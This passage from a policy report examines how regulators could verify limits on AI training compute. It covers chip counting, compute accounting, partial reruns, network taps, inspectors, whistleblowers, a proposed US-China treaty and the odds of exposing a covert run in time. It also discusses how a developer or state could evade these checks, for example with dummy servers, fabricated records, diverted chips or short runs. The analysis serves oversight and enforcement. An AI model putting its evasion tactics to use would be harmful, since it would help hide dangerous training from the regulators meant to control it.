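The most detailed plans for checking a declaration come from two 2025 reports, by Baker and colleagues at RAND and by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Both were written for agreements between countries, but a domestic regulator could use many of the same methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, both reports include a register of chip locations, on-site inspectors, short-notice inspections and staff interviews.

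An inspector would start by counting chips. The developer declares which chips it owns or rents and where they are, and the inspector compares this with the sellers' records and then visits the sites. The inspector should also switch on some of the machines, because dummy servers were allegedly used in the Super Micro case.

The inspector then checks whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s, which can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The developer declares a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work for customers, 2 × 10²⁵ in total. The remaining 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to break a cap of 10²⁵. If the developer says the chips were idle, the inspector can use power meters to test that claim, because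 busy chips draw much more electricity than idle ones.

This works less well for a larger developer. If the developer had 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use less than 3 per cent of their capacity over the same period. If the inspector knew only that the chips had achieved between 35 and 45 per cent of their maximum speed, the uncertainty in either direction would be more than four times the size of the illegal run. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better estimates of how fast a given workload should run and how much power it should draw.

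An inspector can check whether a declared training run was what the developer claims by repeating part of it. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training. The inspector picks two consecutive copies, starts from the earlier one, and reruns the declared code on the declared data to see whether it produces the later one, using a small set of computers that both sides trust. If the result does not match, the declaration is wrong. Repeating several randomly chosen stretches takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. This method could also help establish how much text a developer used, which nobody can determine from a model's published weights. Inspectors would still need a way to detect records fabricated to pass the check.

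Another method is to put a device called a network tap on the cables between chips. During training, large numbers of chips constantly exchange data, and the tap would let an inspector compare that traffic with the declared work. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), Cankaya estimated that taps on a data centre's external connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of its price. Traffic between the chips inside is much heavier, and Cankaya expects operators would have to introduce taps there in stages.

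### Records, inspectors and interviews

Several simpler methods have precedents in other industries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) collects many of them and examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. These methods would also help enforce a limit on training compute.

One way to detect undeclared training is to make developers keep records of their code, computing work and meetings, and hand over any that an inspector requests. For code, Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger, which would expose any later change. Staff at Volkswagen and ZTE removed incriminating records, but this would have achieved little if the regulator had already held signed copies. A developer could still leave an illegal training run out of the ledger from the beginning, so the inspector would have to compare the ledger with power readings.

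Inspectors could also work at the developer's sites permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Japan's regulator, by contrast, relied heavily on Tokyo Electric's own reports. Inspectors could visit sites without a resident inspector at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such inspections at any facility in a member state, and the state may not refuse them. No country has yet requested one, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a determined violator.

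Interviews let an inspector question staff separately and look for contradictions. ZTE's outside lawyers repeated in good faith what the company had told them, so the inspector should speak to the people who schedule jobs on the chips as well as to the company's representatives. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple to arrange but can't say how effective they would be, since that depends on how well the participants lie. Lie detectors would not remove that uncertainty. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

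A regulator could also ask at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement that no prohibited work is under way. Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent violator. A cheating developer would still have to find several people willing to sign a false statement or choose signatories who did not know about the work. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements.

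### What exists today and what needs development

The table combines the assessments of Baker and colleagues, Scher, and Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and satellite images | Who owns chips, and where large sites are | In use by researchers |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Any kind of violation, if someone talks | Could start with little preparation |
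| Intelligence gathering | Secret sites and projects | In use by governments |
| Resident inspectors and compulsory records | False accounts of the work at a known site | In use in other industries |
| Power sensors and partial reruns | Missing computation and false training records | Needs vetted equipment and better methods |
| Network taps | Work that differs from the declaration | Needs equipment and ways to interpret the traffic |
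| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Simple versions are common, but a determined owner could defeat them |

Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods available to regulators now therefore depend mostly on people and documents, as in the older corporate cases. Baker and colleagues also warn that inspections could expose trade secrets, which is one reason to use equipment that reveals only whether a declaration is accurate.

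Opinions differ on how soon the technology could be ready. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay, estimates one to two years. Its author helped write the plan it describes, a proposed US-China agreement, and had recently recommended grants for organisations that build such technology. In a summary of the same plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

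Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. He also rejects the claim that these systems would let countries cooperate without trusting each other, because countries would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the initial declaration of how many chips exist. A domestic regulator would have less trouble trusting the inspectors, because it appoints them itself, but would have the same difficulty with the initial declaration.

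### The proposed treaty

In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed that a group of countries led by the United States and China regulate AI training runs by size. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. The ban would cover new runs as large as the one behind DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

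The treaty would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so one unmonitored group of that size could hardly break the ban. But it could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so the limit on chips would not stop anyone skipping the approval process for smaller runs.

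Governments would first find the existing chips, using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory onward. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities and would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Scher and colleagues hope that security features inside the chips could later replace some inspections.

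Satellites could not detect an illegal group of 17 chips, so enforcing the 16-chip rule would depend on the records and on people who know where the chips are. A higher cap would be much easier to enforce. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which about 290,000 H100s would take 100 days to reach.

Koopmanschap and Barten point to a last resort for chips already in monitored facilities. If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut off, which needs no new technology. That would be an expensive response to an uncertain reading, but a developer that knew it could happen would have a strong reason to keep clear records.

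Scher and colleagues believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient if it took effect now. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it and that progress in AI could make it less effective.

### Verifying restrictions on research

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let a developer train a more capable model without exceeding the cap. Scher's 2026 study lists 28 ways to check or support such restrictions, but Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify compliance. Scher argues that secret AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

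Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher calls equipment on that scale "effectively undetectable" and knows of no way to find all of it. A developer that secretly tested a forbidden idea on such equipment would leave almost no outside trace.

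Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve the best models eventually need larger numbers of chips, which are easier to detect. Detection is also easier because a limited number of people have the necessary skills. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, few enough for a system of interviews. But that advantage could disappear if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, since a secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any experts.

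Scher favours automated checks for known developers. An AI system could read the company's code and experiment records and notify inspectors only of suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system. For secret projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best, and considers data centres unknown to the authorities the hardest problem.

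### How much computing power a state could divert

The US–Chinese plan that Friedman criticises is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the time the agreement began.

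The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and the United States' use of the plan's detection policies are competent. It counts a diversion as successful if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of it, even if American officials have strong suspicions, as California's regulators had about Volkswagen for 17 months. The range comes from the group's own judgement and modelling. Its members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan and still consider the subject very uncertain. *Introducing Plan A* uses a single figure of 1.5 per cent, slightly above the top of the range, for the chips that investigators could not trace.

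In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million. The group can accept a leak of this size because it is comparing rival projects. It expects such a project to advance slowly and, according to *Introducing Plan A*, to take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The same leak would be much more serious for a regulator enforcing a fixed cap. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips, of which 0.1 per cent is about 20,000 and 1.4 per cent is about 280,000. If each chip performed like an H100 and they all worked together, 20,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks, and 280,000 would reach it in about a day.

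The estimate does not apply to a private firm, however, because a firm lacks a government's power to assign intelligence services to the project, order domestic chip makers to falsify their records and keep foreign inspectors away. Courts in the firm's own country can order searches and make its employees, suppliers and bankers testify. Its chip purchases also appear in the accounts of sellers that could be punished for helping it. A firm whose government wanted the project to succeed would be much better protected, as ZTE was when American investigators could not search its offices in Shenzhen.

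In one respect, a large developer would have an easier task than a government that must first divert chips, because it already owns or rents enough for lawful work and could use those for an illegal run. Detecting that run would depend less on what share of the world's chips might be missing than on how accurately inspectors could account for compute at the developer's declared sites. If those sites held 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to account for at least 97 per cent of the capacity over 100 days to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

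## Whether exposure would come before a training run ends

The cartel studies suggest an exposure rate of 10 to 20 per cent a year, but a frontier training run takes only a few months. At 15 per cent a year, a regulator would have about an 8 per cent chance of learning of a six-month run before it finished. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even if the true chance were three times as high, a regulator would not catch most illegal runs in progress.

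### How long a run and its preparation take

In Epoch AI's table of training times for notable models, all six models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP took between 89 and 104 days. xAI's Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4 but took 90 days, compared with GPT-4's 95, because xAI had more and faster chips. The table ends in July 2025, so it does not cover the leading models of 2026.

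A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this growth to stop at around nine months. A developer that starts a month later loses a month of computation but can use better methods and cheaper chips for the whole run. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, for a combined yearly gain of 4.05-fold. For a developer with a fixed finishing date, the best run length is 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or 0.71 years. This gives Epoch AI's central estimate of about 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14 months. A six-month run is longer than any of the six in the table but shorter than Epoch AI's central estimate.

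A violator might change the length of the training run to avoid detection. A developer with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP by using 3 per cent of them for about 100 days or 30 per cent for about ten. The shorter run leaves less time for a leak but creates a much larger discrepancy in the developer's compute accounts.

Preparation times vary more. According to Epoch AI, a developer can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips almost immediately, enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year. A new $3 billion data centre usually takes one to two years and the largest ones take two to three, though xAI finished its first Memphis site in 122 days. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power.

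Two years of preparation is therefore realistic only for a violator that builds a large data centre for the purpose. The chips for a 100-day run at the EU threshold cost about $90 million and take half a year to buy. A leading developer already has enough chips.

### The chance of exposure in time

If the risk of exposure is a constant 15 per cent a year, the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − 0.85ᵗ, or 7.8 per cent for a six-month run. If the run follows two years of preparation that carry the same annual risk, the chance over the whole period is 33 per cent. The table shows the chance for different rates and lengths of time.

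| Time at risk | 5% a year | 15% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-day run | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Six-month run | 3% | 8% | 16% |
| Nine-month run | 4% | 11% | 23% |
| Six-month run and half a year of preparation | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Six-month run and two years of preparation | 12% | 33% | 59% |

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. A regulator with a 15 per cent chance of detection each year would need about 14 years to reach that level.

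A 90 per cent chance of exposure within six months would require an exposure rate about 28 times the cartel rate. (The cartel figure of 15 per cent a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.163 a year, and the required rate is 4.6.) Violations would then come to light after 79 days on average. For a 100-day run, the rate would have to be about 52 times the cartel rate. Even a 50 per cent chance of catching a six-month run would require more than eight times the cartel rate.

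The calculation assumes that preparation is as risky as training, which is doubtful. A regulator that notices a large chip purchase has not found anything illegal. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that the final run is the last step in a long process of experiments and data generation, most of which could be lawful. If the risk during preparation were cut to a third and the risk during training stayed the same, the total over two and a half years would be 17 per cent, about half the original figure. If instead the risk during training were tripled, because more people would then see the total compute, and the risk during preparation stayed the same, the total would be 43 per cent.

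A constant rate is also a simplification. The risk of exposure could rise sharply near the end of a run, when staff begin testing the model and notice that it is unusually capable. That would make eventual exposure more likely, but it might come too late for a regulator to stop the run.

### Where the kinds of evidence disagree

Grimes's insider formula predicts that small cartels will almost never be exposed. If five managers at each of four firms knew about a cartel, his highest leak rate would imply about a 0.5 per cent chance that any of the 20 exposed it in a given year. A cartel would need about 660 insiders for the formula to give the 15 per cent annual chance reported in the cartel studies.

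Part of this gap arises because the cartel rate includes cartels that collapsed on their own. The formula also leaves out customer complaints. A cartel member can win immunity by confessing first, but insiders to the government secrets Grimes used to estimate his leak rate could not. The formula therefore estimates only the risk from ordinary staff leaks. A secret project inside one firm has no overcharged customers or rival partners, so its exposure rate could be well below the cartel rate unless other outsiders can detect it.

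The Andersen study by Dyck and colleagues appears to contradict the cartel rate. A yearly risk of 15 per cent should eventually expose most violations, but the study estimated that two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. Both can be true if the yearly chance of discovery is only about 5 per cent and many violations end before anyone discovers them.

This matters for AI because a regulator must discover a run to stop it. If discovery is that rare for AI too, the chance of catching a six-month run is nearer 3 per cent than 8. But the two studies cover different offences, so the match between them could be a coincidence.

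The evidence from chip smuggling is also mixed. Export agents stopped one of Alan Hao Hsu's shipments within about four months, but Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled to China is more than twice the documented amount. The cases in court may be the ones that agents found quickly.

### How covert training differs from the precedents

Some features of AI training should make exposure more likely than in the older cases. Large data centres need cooling equipment that is visible from above, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes researchers who use it to estimate a site's power consumption. Epoch AI normally assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Outsiders could therefore find a new site months before any run began there.

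But power use is becoming less revealing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the growth in chip performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. After three years of such progress, a 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1 megawatt instead of 4, no more than some ordinary commercial buildings use. A government could also avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce the roughly 130 megawatts of electricity that 100,000 H100s need.

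Automation could make alarmed staff less likely to expose a covert project. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the AI Futures Project, one reply calls covert projects "much more worrying" if an agreement begins only after AI has greatly accelerated its own development. A project at that stage might need few human researchers, so fewer people could object.

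| Difference from the older cases | Effect on exposure | Who argues it or supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms make advanced chips, so inspectors could trace them | Likelier | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Large sites have visible cooling equipment | Likelier | 404 Media, citing Epoch AI's researchers |
| Many staff fear the technology | Likelier | Mills's report on Anthropic and OpenAI |
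| A run takes months, while the older violations lasted years | Less likely before the run ends | Epoch AI's training times |
| Small sites employ few people and leave few traces | Less likely | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| AI systems could replace human experts | Less likely | Scher |
| A government could protect or power the project | Less likely | Scher and Thiergart, on power, and ZTE's case, on protection |

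Chip tracing and satellite images mainly reveal preparation at new sites, so they help little against a developer that uses chips it already owns. Alarmed staff are more useful in that case, if some of them know how much compute the run uses. The run's short duration helps the violator wherever it takes place.

A firm regulated by its own government could probably finish a covert training run before being exposed, because the run is short and the firm already has the chips, unless the regulator has continuous access to its data centres. A government that has to build a secret site runs a greater risk of exposure, because construction gives outsiders more time and more physical evidence.

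### What a regulator can still do after the run

Late exposure can stop a violation that is still going on. Emissions of CFC-11 fell quickly after scientists and campaigners exposed the trade, because factories had to keep using the gas to keep profiting from it. If a regulator discovers a training run after it has finished, there may be no illegal activity left to stop, though the regulator might still be able to seize the model.

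Exposure after a training run ends can still deter. The hypothetical developer in the discussion of Becker's rule stood to gain $4 billion. Suppose it faces a 15 per cent yearly risk of exposure and discounts future costs at 15 per cent a year. If the authorities could fine it only for a violation discovered during a six-month run, the fine would have to exceed about $53 billion to deter it. If they could fine it whenever they discovered the violation, about $7.4 billion would be enough. With a legal deadline of five years from the start of the run, the figure would be about $9.5 billion. Even the lowest of these figures is about 12 times the $600 million that such a developer could be fined under the EU's 3 per cent maximum.

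Most of the deterrence therefore comes from the risk of exposure in the years after the run. A legal deadline for punishing violations can weaken that deterrence. Tokyo Electric, for example, was likely to escape punishment for its oldest falsifications because of such a deadline. A manager who expects to leave within two years may also care little about a fine the company would pay in year six.

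Regulators have already ordered firms to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed using photos from users it had allegedly misled.

But such an order may come too late. If the chance of exposure is 15 per cent a year, there is a 78 per cent chance that a six-month run will still be secret a year after it finishes. By then the developer could have used the model to help train a smaller, lawful successor. Deleting the original would not remove what the successor had learned from it. A court could order the deletion of the successor too, but investigators would have to prove that the original had helped train it. If someone had copied the weights to another country, the court might be unable to recover them.

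Late punishment is also a poor remedy if the cap is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing. Fining a firm can take away its profit but doesn't reverse an accident or an attack. A regulator concerned mainly with unfair competition can therefore accept later detection than one concerned with catastrophic risk.

### Measures that could expose a run in time

The next table compares five measures, starting from the 8 per cent chance of exposing a six-month run. The percentages in the last column are conditional on the stated assumption.

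| Measure | Precedent | Main cost | Chance of exposure within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous checks | US power stations' continuous emissions monitoring | Perhaps 0.1–1% of each new data centre's cost, plus false alarms | 90%, if six monthly checks each have a 32% chance |
| On-site inspectors | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | Salaries and the risk to trade secrets | No estimate |
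| Rewards | US payments for reporting fraud | 10–30% of the penalty, plus staff to sort tips | 22%, if they tripled the exposure rate |
| Leniency | The US cartel programme of 1993 | Some guilty people escape punishment | 12%, if it raised the rate by 62%, as Miller estimated for cartels |
| Personal liability | Chief executives' certification of US company accounts | Long trials, and witnesses who fear prosecution | No estimate |

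Continuous checks could raise the detection rate most because they give the regulator repeated chances to notice the same run. Six monthly checks, each with a 32 per cent chance of detecting the run, would have about a 10 per cent chance of all missing it (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). Weekly checks over the same six months would each need only an 8.5 per cent chance of detection to achieve the same result. Frequent checks also cause more false alarms. If each weekly check had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest developer, 23 per cent of honest developers would face at least one false alarm within six months.

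The calculation also assumes that a developer that fools one check might not fool the next. But engineers on the Caribbean Princess fed clean seawater through a sealed meter, a trick that could defeat every reading. A regulator would need different kinds of checks. Three methods that each had a 54 per cent chance of detecting the run would together have a 90 per cent chance, if the same deception could not defeat all of them.

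The cost estimate, from Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, would be $3 million to $30 million for a $3 billion data centre. A domestic regulator could start with power meters and workload records while better tools were being developed.

On-site inspectors are available sooner, and they can investigate an odd reading the same day. Ten inspectors at an assumed $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million a year per site. That is little compared with the price of a frontier cluster, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that enforcement becomes more expensive as the threshold falls, because more firms can break it.

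Rewards can encourage whistleblowers to expose a run that the instruments miss, and Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, suggests that Congress could set up a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling. The table's assumption that rewards triple the exposure rate is generous. It is based on the finding that US employees exposed about three times the share of detected frauds in healthcare as in other industries, and rewards explain only part of that difference.

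The regulator would also have to act quickly on a tip. The Tokyo Electric allegations took two years to become public, which is longer than any training run in Epoch AI's table. Regulators could decide in advance which records they would demand and which judge could order a pause.

Leniency costs less than a reward because the regulator pays nothing. Miller's estimate comes from cartels, though, so the effect inside one company could be smaller.

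Personal liability would probably prevent more runs than it exposed. Prosecutors need years to convict executives, as the Volkswagen trials show, and junior staff who fear prison may keep quiet. To help expose a run before it ends, a law could require the manager who schedules work on the cluster to sign a statement of its compute use every month. To hide an illegal run, the manager would then have to sign a new false statement each month, and the law could exempt from punishment the first person who came forward to correct one.
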